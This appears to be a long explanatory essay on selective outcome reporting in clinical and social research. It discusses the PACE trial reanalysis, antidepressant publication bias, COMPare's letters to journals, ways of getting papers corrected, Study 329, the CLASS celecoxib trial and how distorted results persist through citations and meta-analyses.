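Only a third as many patients improved after CBT or GET under the protocol's definition as under the published one. The advantage over medical care alone shrank much less, from 14 and 16 percentage points to 10 and 11, because many patients in the comparison group had also met only the looser published definition. The published definition therefore exaggerated a patient's chance of improving much more than it exaggerated the benefit of adding a therapy.

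Wilshire and colleagues conclude that neither therapy significantly outperformed medical care alone on the protocol's measure of overall improvement. That conclusion depends on correcting for multiple testing. The p-values were 0.015 for CBT and 0.010 for GET. The protocol listed six comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 6, or about 0.008, which neither result meets. But the protocol didn't specify a correction. It set the threshold for primary outcomes at 0.05, which both results meet. Wilshire and colleagues took the Bonferroni method from the later statistical analysis plan, which had only five comparisons and so a threshold of 0.010. GET just meets that threshold and CBT does not.

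The protocol also defined a clinically important difference as two to three times the improvement rate with medical care alone, and 20% against 10% is at the bottom of that range. But the results were far worse than the researchers had expected when they planned the size of the trial. They had assumed that 60% of patients would respond to CBT, 50% to GET and 10% to medical care alone, and only the last figure was right.

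The two parts of the improvement measure also gave different results. On fatigue, 26% of CBT patients and 24% of GET patients met the protocol's criterion, against 13% with medical care alone. On physical function, 61% of GET patients met the criterion, clearly more than the 44% with medical care alone, but only 48% of CBT patients did.

The change of definition matters more for recovery. The published difference was highly significant, but it is not significant under the protocol's definition (p = 0.14). With about 160 patients per group, 7%, 4% and 3% are only around 11, 6 and 5 people, so the trial could easily have missed a small real effect. But the original definition does not support the claim that over a fifth of patients recover with CBT or GET.

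### The case for the trial and the case against it

White, Chalder and Sharpe (2015), in *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial*, defend their trial's change of primary analysis on statistical grounds. They explain that the original measure combined a threshold score with a percentage change and was hard to interpret. Average scores use more of the data, since a yes-or-no measure treats a patient who just misses the threshold like one who got no better at all. Two independent committees approved the change before anyone examined the outcome data. Walwyn, Potts and colleagues (2013) present the analysis plan in *A randomised trial of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise*. The plan dates from May 2010, and they wrote it without consulting the trial database.

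Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, add that the primary outcomes never changed, only their scoring. The questionnaires did stay the same, but under the CONSORT standard an outcome's definition includes how it is summarised, so replacing the share of patients who improved with an average score does change the outcome. Their objection to the Bonferroni correction is stronger. They argue that the reanalysis concerned two comparisons, CBT and GET each against medical care alone. Correcting for two comparisons gives a threshold of 0.025, which both therapies meet.

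Wilshire and Kindlon's reply, *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial* (2019), defends the figure of six on the grounds that they aimed to follow the protocol, which lists six comparisons. Sharpe and colleagues had also accused them of leaving out the pacing group, but the reply points out that all their overall tests included it.

Wilshire and colleagues mainly argue that a protocol should bind researchers except in extreme circumstances. The investigators changed the primary analysis months after data collection had ended. By then they could already have had an impression of the results, because patients and therapists knew who was getting which treatment. Committee approval doesn't remove that problem, and the public could not read the new plan until 2013, two years after the main results. Wilshire and colleagues accept that average scores were worth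 reporting but argue that the planned analysis should have come first. Publishing both would have met the statistical objection without hiding anything, and the investigators have no good answer to this point.

The new recovery criteria are harder to defend. White, Goldsmith and colleagues (2013) argue in *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* that the old threshold of 85 for physical function would exclude about half of the general working-age population. They subtracted one standard deviation (24) from the population average (84) to get 60, although the protocol had put the same boundary at about 70. But patients needed a score of 65 or less to enter the trial, so someone could join with 65, decline to 60 and still meet this criterion for recovery. The subtraction is misleading because most healthy people score close to 100, while a minority of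 old or ill people pull the average down and widen the spread.

The fatigue criterion has a similar flaw. A patient who answers "more than usual" to seven of the 11 questions and "no more than usual" to the other four scores 7 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 18, which is within the published limit. Yet six "more than usual" answers were enough to enter the trial. The patient would still have had to meet the other three criteria to count as recovered.

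Sharpe and colleagues reply that there is no agreed definition of recovery, that theirs gives rates closer to those in earlier studies and to their clinical experience, and that even under the old criteria recovery was about twice as common with the two therapies. The last claim holds for CBT, but GET's 4% recovery rate is barely above the 3% for medical care alone. Agreement with earlier studies is a poor reason to change a definition, since a trial is supposed to test whether earlier results hold.

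The team says it chose the new criteria before the analysis, but has not said when. The 2010 plan does not list recovery among its outcomes. The recovery paper's hypothesis that CBT and GET would do best is based on the main results, which the team already knew. Nobody outside the team can tell whether it also knew those results when it lowered the thresholds.

The recovery paper disclosed that three thresholds had changed and gave reasons, so COMPare would have counted these changes as correctly reported. But readers who know that a definition has changed still can't tell what the results would have been under the old one.

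The two sides also disagree about whether to trust patients' own ratings when patients know which treatment they are getting. Sharpe and colleagues make the good point that patients rated pacing as more credible than CBT before they started, yet pacing did worse, which is hard to explain by initial expectations alone. Wilshire and colleagues respond that expectations could have changed later, because the manuals for CBT and GET told patients that these treatments worked. They also point to the more objective measures. After a year, GET patients could walk about 30 metres further in six minutes than patients given medical care alone, but neither therapy improved fitness or reduced time lost from work. The fitness results appeared four years after the main paper.

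At a follow-up about two and a half years after patients joined, the groups no longer differed. The trial's investigators emphasise that CBT and GET patients had kept their gains, and that many patients in the other groups had since received one of these therapies. When Wilshire and colleagues excluded everyone who had received further CBT or GET, there was still no difference. But the patients who chose more treatment were not a random sample, so that comparison isn't conclusive either, and the follow-up can't show whether the benefits last.

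### What happened to the treatment guidelines

In 2007 NICE, which issues treatment guidelines for England, recommended CBT and GET for mild or moderate chronic fatigue syndrome, and the PACE results seemed to confirm this advice. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention dropped both treatments from its advice in 2017. In October 2021 NICE stopped recommending GET and limited CBT to helping patients manage their symptoms. The trial team's web page, *PACE Trial* (Queen Mary University of London), objects that the new guideline ignores substantial evidence that both treatments are safe and moderately effective. It also cites a review in which the Health Research Authority, which oversees British health research, found no regulatory concerns about the investigators' conduct.

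NICE's main reason was the quality of the evidence from trials of CBT and GET, not the changed definitions. Its reviewers rated that evidence low or very low, largely because patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms. Many trials had also admitted patients without checking for the worsening after exertion that NICE now considers essential to the diagnosis. Both criticisms would apply to PACE even if it had followed its protocol exactly.

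### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in the journals

FDA files make it possible to measure how much selective reporting distorts antidepressant research as a whole, which a single disputed trial can't show. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients, with the journal articles about them.

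| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 51% of all 74 to be positive. The journals presented 11 trials as positive even though the planned primary outcome had not reached significance. Nine of those articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a favourable one.

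The average effect, measured in standard deviations of the symptom score, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The journals therefore exaggerated the benefit by about a third overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA data for each drug, every drug still did better than placebo. The overall exaggeration came from both selective outcome reporting and publication bias, and most of the hidden negative trials had never been published.

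An update by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) added 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive and 7 of the 15 negative trials as negative, compared with roughly one in ten negative trials of the older drugs. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, an exaggeration of about a fifth, which is smaller than for the older drugs. The improvement is encouraging but rests on a small number of trials.

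### Survey experiments and education programmes

The social sciences have no regulator with a complete file, but an American programme called Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences comes close. It runs survey experiments for researchers and publishes the full questionnaires and data. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2015), in *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments*, compared the questionnaires with the published papers. About 60% of the papers left out at least one outcome, 30% left out an experimental condition, and about 80% left out one or both.

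A companion paper on psychology experiments from the same programme used the public data to calculate the missing results. About 70% of the studies had not reported all their outcomes. The reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones, and about three times as likely to be statistically significant. A questionnaire is weaker evidence of a plan than a protocol, because researchers may include questions that they never meant to use as outcomes. But if researchers had left out questions only for that reason, there would be little reason to expect so large a gap.

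*Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compares evaluators rather than recovering missing results. It uses studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, an American government database that screens education research for quality. The average benefit was roughly 0.3 standard deviations in studies that a programme's developer had carried out or commissioned, and less than 0.2 in independent studies. Wolf and colleagues also found evidence against the innocent explanation that developers happened to be testing better programmes.

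The gap doesn't measure selective reporting directly, because it can have other causes. Developers may take more care that schools use their programme properly, or choose tests that closely match its content. They can also leave disappointing studies unpublished, and a database of published studies can't show how often they do.

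## Getting a published report corrected

A reader who finds an undeclared change of outcomes in a paper can ask the journal to correct it. Almost every way of getting a correction depends on the journal's editors, who approved the paper.

### The routes

Many doctors look papers up on PubMed, a free index run by the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), and read only the abstract. NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed* explains which notices PubMed links to a paper. The table lists the routes from weakest to strongest, except republication by others, which comes last because it bypasses the original journal.

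| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | What a reader of the original paper sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online comment | The journal's editors | Hours to days | A comment on the journal's website, sometimes only after logging in |
| Letter to the editor | The journal's editors | Often months | A "Comment in" link on PubMed; the paper does not change |
| Formal correction | The journal's editors, normally with the authors | No fixed limit | An "Erratum in" link on PubMed and, at some journals, a corrected text |
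| Expression of concern | The journal's editors | No fixed limit | An "Expression of concern in" link on PubMed; the paper does not change |
| Retraction | The journal's editors | Often years | The label "Retracted Publication" and a link to the notice |
| Republication by others | Another journal's editors, and whoever holds the data | Years | Often nothing |

A correction changes the published record, while a letter only adds a criticism to it. In *Corrections and Version Control*, the ICMJE, the editors' committee that made registration compulsory, limits corrections to errors of fact that someone should have noticed at publication and directs matters of debate to letters. An undeclared change of primary outcome is an error of fact, because anyone can check it against a dated document. Whether the new outcome was a better choice is debatable, and raising both points together makes it easier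 for an editor to treat the whole complaint as debate.

The ICMJE rules require both a notice that details the changes and a new version of the article, but practice varies. Under BMJ's *Correction and retraction policies*, the notice and the article are linked to each other, but the editor decides whether to change the article itself. ICMJE also lets editors decline to correct papers more than about ten years old, because the authors or the data may be unavailable, so it is best to complain early.

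An expression of concern warns readers while the journal investigates. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, issued separate guidance on these notices in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should publish one when the concerns are credible and substantial but they can't yet tell whether the paper needs a correction or a retraction. COPE particularly recommends this if the inquiry will take several months. The notice is supposed to be temporary, but it can become permanent if nobody resolves the concerns. Retraction Watch complained in *When — and how — should journals flag papers* (2018) that some of these notices stay in place indefinitely.

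COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) reserve retraction for papers whose findings readers cannot rely on. The editor, not the publisher, makes the final decision, and there is no deadline. A study of excess deaths published in *BMJ Public Health* received an expression of concern in 2024, but its publisher retracted it only in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Controversial study on excess deaths during Covid-19 retracted*.

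Leaving out results can be grounds for retraction. In November 2026 *The Lancet* retracted a 2006 case report that blamed a baby's death on codeine in breast milk. Global News' *Lancet retracts study linking infant's death to codeine in breast milk* reports that a hospital inquiry found the report had omitted important data, including the drug concentrations in the baby's blood, and called this falsification. Many years earlier, doctors in Edinburgh had written in *The Lancet* that they doubted the report's conclusion. The baby's mother says that the original manuscript contained the data and that the journal asked for a one-page version. *The Lancet* confirms that it wanted a shorter text but holds authors responsible for what they leave out.

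If a trial's data are sound and only the report is misleading, retraction with republication may be more suitable. The journal retracts the paper and publishes a revised version with an explanation. ICMJE allows this when the error was honest and the new version passes further review. *Annals of Internal Medicine* did this in 2026 for a report of a trial of long COVID treatments that had omitted the dosing of one of the drugs. The journal published the new version on the same day as the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts, republishes paper on Long COVID treatment trial* (2026).

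### Writing the letter

The COMPare team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials in which it had found undeclared discrepancies. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues have posted the first letter they sent to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, about a trial of nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, for preventing skin cancer. The letter cites the paper and its registry entry, then states in one sentence that the paper reported four of the trial's ten prespecified secondary outcomes. An attached table lists the planned outcomes, with "data not reported" where a result is missing. The team doesn't speculate in the letter about why the results are missing or claim that they would change the trial's conclusion.

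*JAMA*'s editors objected that some of COMPare's letters gave only the number of discrepancies, not the outcomes concerned, and that every letter repeated some of the same text. The team had put the details on its website because of *JAMA*'s word limit. It then named every misreported outcome in its later letters to *JAMA*, but *JAMA* did not publish those either. Naming the outcomes is still better, because an editor can then check the complaint without looking elsewhere for the details.

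For the hypothetical trial of exercise for back pain, a letter might read:

> The last version of this trial's registry entry before recruitment began, dated 3 March 2024, lists one primary outcome, pain intensity at three months, and eleven secondary outcomes. The paper reports two of the secondary outcomes, sleep quality and walking distance. It omits pain intensity, mood, painkiller use, days off work and the six other outcomes in the attached table, and does not mention any change of plan. Under the CONSORT standard, authors should report all prespecified outcomes and explain any changes. We ask the authors to provide the ten missing results, and the journal to publish a correction that identifies the registered primary outcome.

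A sentence about motive would weaken this letter, because the authors could deny the motive and ignore the rest. COMPare's letters never mentioned motives, yet one team still replied that its investigators had no vested interests.

Time is short. *The Lancet* accepted letters for only two weeks after a trial appeared, and the *New England Journal* for three.

### What happened to COMPare's letters

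Goldacre and colleagues followed the letters for a year after sending the last one.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | Delay | Trials with corrected outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 online, 2 of them also in print | None online | 0 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2, online only | None | 1 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | – | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 (80%), in print | 150 days on average | 0 |
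| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | – | 0 |
| All | 58 | 23 (40%) | Median 99 days | 1 |

The median of 99 days understates the wait for print because it includes seven letters that appeared online immediately. The slowest letter in *The Lancet* took 257 days. By then, many of the trial's readers had probably stopped following it.

Even the published letters rarely led to a correction. The exception was REEACT, a trial of computerised therapy for depression, for which the *BMJ* issued a 149-word correction. REEACT's investigators had first replied that the only deviation they could see was a larger sample than planned, which they did not consider "a hanging offence". About three weeks later, they accepted that they had not been entirely transparent about a change in the primary depression outcome. The *BMJ* did not correct its other trial, in which COMPare had found similar discrepancies.

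*Annals* published all five letters online, but its editors posted the same comment under four of them, cautioning readers against relying on COMPare's assessments. The editors later printed an unsigned full-page critique and refused to print COMPare's reply. After the editors' comment, none of the trials' authors responded to the points about their outcomes, though the editors later said they had not meant to discourage replies. In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication with their trials. It told journalists it had planned this change before COMPare complained.

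These are five of the most prominent medical journals, and their editors knew the letters came from a coordinated audit. A single letter to a smaller journal might be more or less likely to succeed.

### The reasons editors and trialists gave

The *Annals* editors made the best case for not correcting the papers. They wrote that, in their experience, prespecified outcomes and methods are sometimes poor or wrong, and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". The *New England Journal* likewise said that it relied on the judgement of its reviewers, statisticians and editors to choose which data to include in each paper.

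They are right that following a bad plan exactly helps nobody. But CONSORT already permits declared changes, so their argument is no reason to leave a change of outcomes undeclared. Leaving the choice to editors doesn't remove the risk of bias either, because editors have also seen the results and may prefer the interesting ones.

The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* also argued that they had no space for every secondary outcome. This is unconvincing because papers in both journals included undeclared new outcomes. One trial team published in *The Lancet* blamed the word limit for not fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, but its paper included 16 outcomes it had not planned. Journals can also put results in an online appendix.

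The *New England Journal* also replied that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol themselves. This was more realistic there than at the other journals, because most of its trials had a public protocol. But few readers have hours to spare for the comparison, and most reasonably assume the journal has already done it.

*JAMA* said that inaccurate registry entries were a matter for the registries, and some trialists said they had just forgotten to register an outcome. That will sometimes be true, and a sentence in the paper could explain it. Three teams said they should have updated the registry to match the paper, but they should have explained the change in the paper instead. Updating the registry would have made the change harder to find.

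The most serious reply from trialists came from the investigators of PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure. They said that before they were unblinded and could compare the treatment groups, they had published their analysis plan and registered every outcome they reported. If so, the results cannot have guided their choice of outcomes. That is a good answer to a charge of bias, but they should still have declared the changes. Outsiders would also have struggled to identify the plan, because ClinicalTrials.gov listed one set of outcomes in February 2015 and another in July, and neither matched the protocol of June 2015.

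Editors and trialists argued that a discrepancy doesn't matter if it doesn't change the main result. This may well be right for PATHWAY-2, where one drug did much better than the others. But readers can't judge whether a missing result matters until they have seen it, so accepting the argument means trusting the authors.

Twenty teams of trialists replied to the 23 published letters, and Goldacre and colleagues analysed the replies. Eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, but only two of them did so without adding caveats or further mistakes about the reporting rules. The analysis compares the eight with all 58 misreported trials, which is a little unfair because most of the other teams had no published letter to answer. Goldacre and colleagues were also judging replies to their own criticism, so their label of "rhetoric" for some of the arguments is not neutral. They published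 the correspondence, so others can check it.

### Study 329

In 2001 the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* published Study 329, a trial that compared the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) with a placebo and an older antidepressant, imipramine, in 275 adolescents with major depression. Paroxetine's manufacturer, now GlaxoSmithKline, funded the trial. In the paper, Keller and colleagues concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

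The protocol had two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression: the change in total score over eight weeks and the share of patients who responded to treatment. Paroxetine was not significantly better than placebo on either, or on any of the protocol's six secondary outcomes. The paper emphasised four other measures on which paroxetine was significantly better, such as the scale's single item on depressed mood. In a 2008 article, Jureidini and colleagues counted 27 outcomes that the researchers had tested, of which only these four were significant. The psychiatrist David Healy, who later helped to reanalyse the trial, writes that *JAMA* rejected the paper before another journal accepted it.

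The FDA criticised the study in 2002, and by 2003 critics were calling for a retraction. The 2001 paper still carried no notice in 2012, when GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents. The settlement also covered an allegation that the paper was misleading and that the company had helped to prepare and publish it.

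Researchers outside the original team then republished the trial. Peter Doshi, a senior editor at the *BMJ*, had founded Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT), an initiative that encourages the publication or formal correction of abandoned and misreported trials. Outside researchers can do the work if the original investigators do not. According to Applied Clinical Trials, Study 329 was the first trial that the *BMJ* reanalysed and published under RIAT.

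The reanalysis, *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury and colleagues, 2015), used the outcomes in the protocol. Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and by 9.1 with placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Serious harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour, were also more common with paroxetine. *Restoring Study 329* concluded that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe for this age group, the opposite of the original conclusion.

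Experts in Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* predicted that the reanalysis would have little effect on prescribing, because the FDA had first warned about paroxetine's risks for young people more than a decade earlier. Doctors who followed the FDA's advice were therefore warned long before the paper's readers were.

The journal added its first notice, an expression of concern, on 30 September 2025. Three weeks earlier, the lawyer George Murgatroyd had sued the journal's publisher, Elsevier, and the academy that owns the journal. In Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025), Murgatroyd and Jureidini, who co-wrote the reanalysis, attribute the notice to the lawsuit. The academy calls the notice an interim measure during a review and has not explained its timing. The notice refers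 to "concerns that have been raised about the article" without specifying them. Doshi criticised this lack of detail and asked who was carrying out the review, what it would cover and when it would end.

A judge dismissed the lawsuit on 24 March 2026. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026) explains that Murgatroyd lacked standing under a consumer protection law because he had not shown that a journal article counts as a consumer good. The ruling did not settle whether the paper is misleading. Murgatroyd has since filed another suit, in which he no longer asks for a retraction. Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* reports that Murgatroyd now wants Elsevier to show customers a corrective notice before they pay for the article.

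As of late 2026, 25 years after publication and 11 years after the reanalysis, the journal has neither corrected nor retracted the paper. The paper remains on sale with an expression of concern.

### When a correction has failed

Readers of a paper can miss a notice about it. STAT's *Flawed study on the antidepressant Paxil came with a cautionary note* reported in April 2026 that the notice on Study 329 was hard to find. Murgatroyd had already complained to NLM in a *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (2026), asking it, among other things, to make sure PubMed displayed the notice prominently and accurately.

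To check whether a correction has worked, it helps to view the paper as an ordinary reader would, without logging in. The PubMed abstract is the best place to start. NLM links the correction notice to the paper but relies on the publisher to update the abstract. If the publisher doesn't, the old claim stays in the abstract, and the only warning is a link that many readers will not follow.

If PubMed shows no link, the journal may have published the criticism in a form that PubMed doesn't index. NLM requires a correction to have a label and a citable place in the journal. Gøtzsche points out in *Leading medical journals conceal suicide risk and other drug harms* that PubMed doesn't index the *BMJ*'s online comments, for example. During COMPare's project, anyone could read a trial's abstract at *Annals*, but readers needed an account to see the comments on the trial's misreported outcomes.

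The web page and the PDF also need separate checks. *JAMA's landmark antidepressant study still doesn't tell the whole story*, by Demasi, describes a 20-year-old paper on antidepressants in pregnancy whose authors had failed to disclose many payments from drug companies. *JAMA* published the missing disclosures as a correction, but the free online text still has the incomplete list. *JAMA* replied that its practice at the time was to attach the notice to the end of the PDF, where web page readers would not see it.

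Finally, the notice may correct something other than the misreported outcomes. After Gilead Sciences withheld a protocol that an *Annals* paper had said would be available, the journal corrected that statement but not the trial's misreported outcomes.

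## Why selectively reported results go on being cited

A journal can correct its own article, but not the papers, reviews and guidelines that have already used the result. A selectively reported result from CLASS, a trial of the painkiller celecoxib, spread widely before most readers heard of a problem.

### The CLASS trial

Traditional anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and diclofenac can cause ulcers that bleed or perforate the gut. Researchers hoped that a newer class of drugs, the COX-2 inhibitors, would cause fewer of these complications. Pharmacia, which made the COX-2 inhibitor celecoxib (sold as Celebrex), funded CLASS, a trial that compared it with ibuprofen and diclofenac in about 8,000 people with arthritis. *Gastrointestinal toxicity with celecoxib vs nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Silverstein, Faich and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2000) reported that patients on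 celecoxib had fewer ulcers and ulcer complications combined during six months of treatment.

The FDA held the protocols and the full results. *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* (Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe, 2002) describes how the paper differed from them.

| | Protocols | Paper in *JAMA* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Two trials, one against each older drug | One trial with three groups |
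| Longest follow-up | 15 months (ibuprofen) and 12 months (diclofenac) | 6 months |
| Main outcome | Ulcer complications: bleeding, perforation or obstruction | Ulcer complications, and ulcers that caused symptoms |
| Test for claiming a difference | Significant against the older drugs combined and against each one separately | Comparison with the older drugs combined |

The analysis specified in the protocols found similar numbers of ulcer complications in the groups. Almost all the complications in the second half of the trials occurred in people taking celecoxib, so reporting only the first six months left out the data that removed its advantage. The investigators had the longer results when they submitted the paper but did not tell *JAMA* about them. Arznei-telegramm's *Manipulation of data in favour of COX-2-inhibitors in CLASS and VIGOR* reports that the writer of the journal's accompanying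 editorial also received only the six-month data.

The investigators replied that the later comparison was unfair because many patients with stomach problems, who were the most likely to develop complications, had dropped out of the groups taking the older drugs. Jüni and colleagues found no sudden rise in withdrawals after six months and no good evidence that these patients were at higher risk. The paper's defenders also pointed out that it had acknowledged missing its primary outcome. As with PACE, the remedy was to publish both analyses.

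The FDA put its review online in early 2001, and *JAMA* printed two critical letters that November. By mid-2002, 169 articles had cited the paper, more than ten times as many as cited any other article in the same issue, and buyers had ordered about 30,000 reprints. Most of the 58 physicians at an arthritis workshop in Berne in December 2001 had not realised that the trial was seriously biased. Celecoxib's sales rose from $2.6 billion in 2000 to $3.1 billion in 2001, although nobody can tell how much of the increase was due to the paper.

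### Favourable results attract more citations

A large trial of a heavily marketed drug would have been cited often whatever it found, so testing whether the result itself matters requires a set of trials that includes the disappointing ones. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, used the FDA's files to assemble 105 antidepressant trials, 74 of them from the earlier comparison by Turner and colleagues. They then counted how many of the negative trials journal readers could still recognise as negative.

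| Stage | Trials | Recognisably negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the FDA's files | 105 | 52 (50%) |
| Published | 77 | 25 (32%) |
| Published without omitting or switching outcomes to look positive | 77 | 15 (19%) |
| Also stated plainly that the drug did no better than placebo | 77 | 4 (5%) |

The last step removes trials with "spin", where the authors reported a non-significant primary outcome but still presented the drug as effective or promising. One such trial had a p-value of 0.10, but the authors concluded that the drug's effect was "significantly more marked" than that of placebo.

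Citations widened the gap further, as positive trials averaged 92 citations each and negative ones 32. At those rates, the four plainly negative reports would receive only about 2% of all citations to the 77 trials. Part of the difference may be because positive trials appeared in more prominent journals. Negative trials with spin had more citations than those with a clearly negative abstract (36 against 25), but with so few negative trials, chance could explain this.

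The pattern extends beyond drug companies to psychotherapy research, where de Vries and colleagues found that positive trials received an average of 111 citations and negative trials 58.

### Later papers cite reviews instead of the data

Once a claim is in a few reviews, authors can cite the reviews without looking at the original data. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) maps how this happened to a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim, and the 675 citations between them that concerned it.

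Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, had data supporting the claim, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the rest. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to all ten. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so their authors' reputation is unlikely to explain the neglect.

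Reviews then multiplied the apparent support. If a review cites four laboratory papers and fifty later articles cite the review, 200 chains of citation lead back to the same four papers without adding any new data. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553. A single review was a link in 63% of those chains. These counts reflect how much the literature depended on a few reviews, not how many researchers had independently reached the same view.

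The claim also became stronger as papers repeated it. One laboratory had found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited its results as confirmation. Other researchers had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and later papers cited them when stating that the deposits come first.

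Greenberg studied a single claim and had to judge which data counted against it, although a colleague checked the coding of all the papers with original data. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applies Greenberg's method to surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs and reports a similar result. In its network of 72 studies, a paper questioning the operation had only two citations.

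Authors who cite a trial directly can also distort its results. *Tivozanib in renal cell carcinoma* examines 229 articles that cited a trial of a kidney cancer drug. Of the 151 that discussed the trial's results, two in five contained spin, such as mentioning only the statistically significant results.

### Refutations and notices reach few of the people who cite

In 1993 two large observational studies found about 40% fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, among people who took vitamin E. In 2000 a large randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) classified samples of the articles that cited the 1993 studies by their position on vitamin E.

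| Year of citing article | Favourable | Undecided | Unfavourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

The change came mostly from articles that also cited HOPE. Those that did not cite it were about as favourable in 2001 as in 1997, and not clearly less so in 2005. Tatsioni and colleagues found an even longer delay with beta-carotene, which trials in the mid-1990s had shown does not prevent cancer. Of the 16 articles that cited the main paper in favour of beta-carotene in 2006, ten still supported it, and nine of those ten mentioned none of the trials against it.

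Other authors knew about the refutation and disputed it. Defenders of vitamin E objected that the trials had used the synthetic form, the wrong dose or patients whose disease was too advanced. Some of these objections may be valid, but together they could be used to dismiss almost any negative trial.

This sample probably overstates the belief's persistence, because people who cite the original studies are more likely to agree with them. Refutation also reduced citations of those studies somewhat. By 2006, annual citations of the two vitamin E studies had fallen to 20% of their 1997 level, compared with 55% for other 1993 articles in the same journal.

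Formal notices may do little to reduce citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes a study of 172 trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23, attached expressions of concern to 38 and put other notices on 41. Citations peaked about four to five years after publication and then declined, whether or not a paper had a notice. The notices appeared after five years on average, when citations were probably falling anyway. Since all the papers had the same author, the result may not hold elsewhere.

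A notice also has to reach the copies that people use. Nobody can update the 30,000 reprints of CLASS, or a PDF that a researcher saved years ago. According to the 172-paper study, many notes that publishers had put on article web pages never reached the indexes. Another reader of Retraction Watch exported the records of 47 retracted papers from Web of Science, a citation database. The retractions appeared only in the field for article type, and the reader's reference manager gave no warning.

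### Meta-analyses and guidelines absorb the number

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate. Readers of the estimate rarely look at the individual trials, so one misleading number can influence them without their knowing that the trial exists. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for retracted trials in the VITALITY project, reported in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials, found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled them, and recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials.

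| What changed | Share of meta-analyses |
| --- | --- |
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

Meta-analyses of few trials were the most vulnerable. In 5% of the meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues tried to recalculate, every included trial had been retracted. Many reviewers could have avoided the problem, because 38% of the reviews were published after at least one of their included trials had been retracted.

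The conclusions of 68 reviews changed substantially, and 157 guideline documents had drawn on those reviews. One review had pooled eight trials to test whether droperidol, a drug for nausea after surgery, causes dizziness. All eight trials were later retracted, which left the review with no evidence on that question. A guideline that cites the review describes the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established, based partly on "valid meta-analyses".

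The 157 sets of recommendations were not necessarily all wrong. The same guideline cites the droperidol review but does not use another result in it that changed. However, the search missed guidelines in other languages and those that cited a retracted trial directly. Xu and colleagues also state that a retracted trial affects three reviews on average, but this average covers only the 312 trials that at least one review had pooled and excludes the other 1,018, which affected none.

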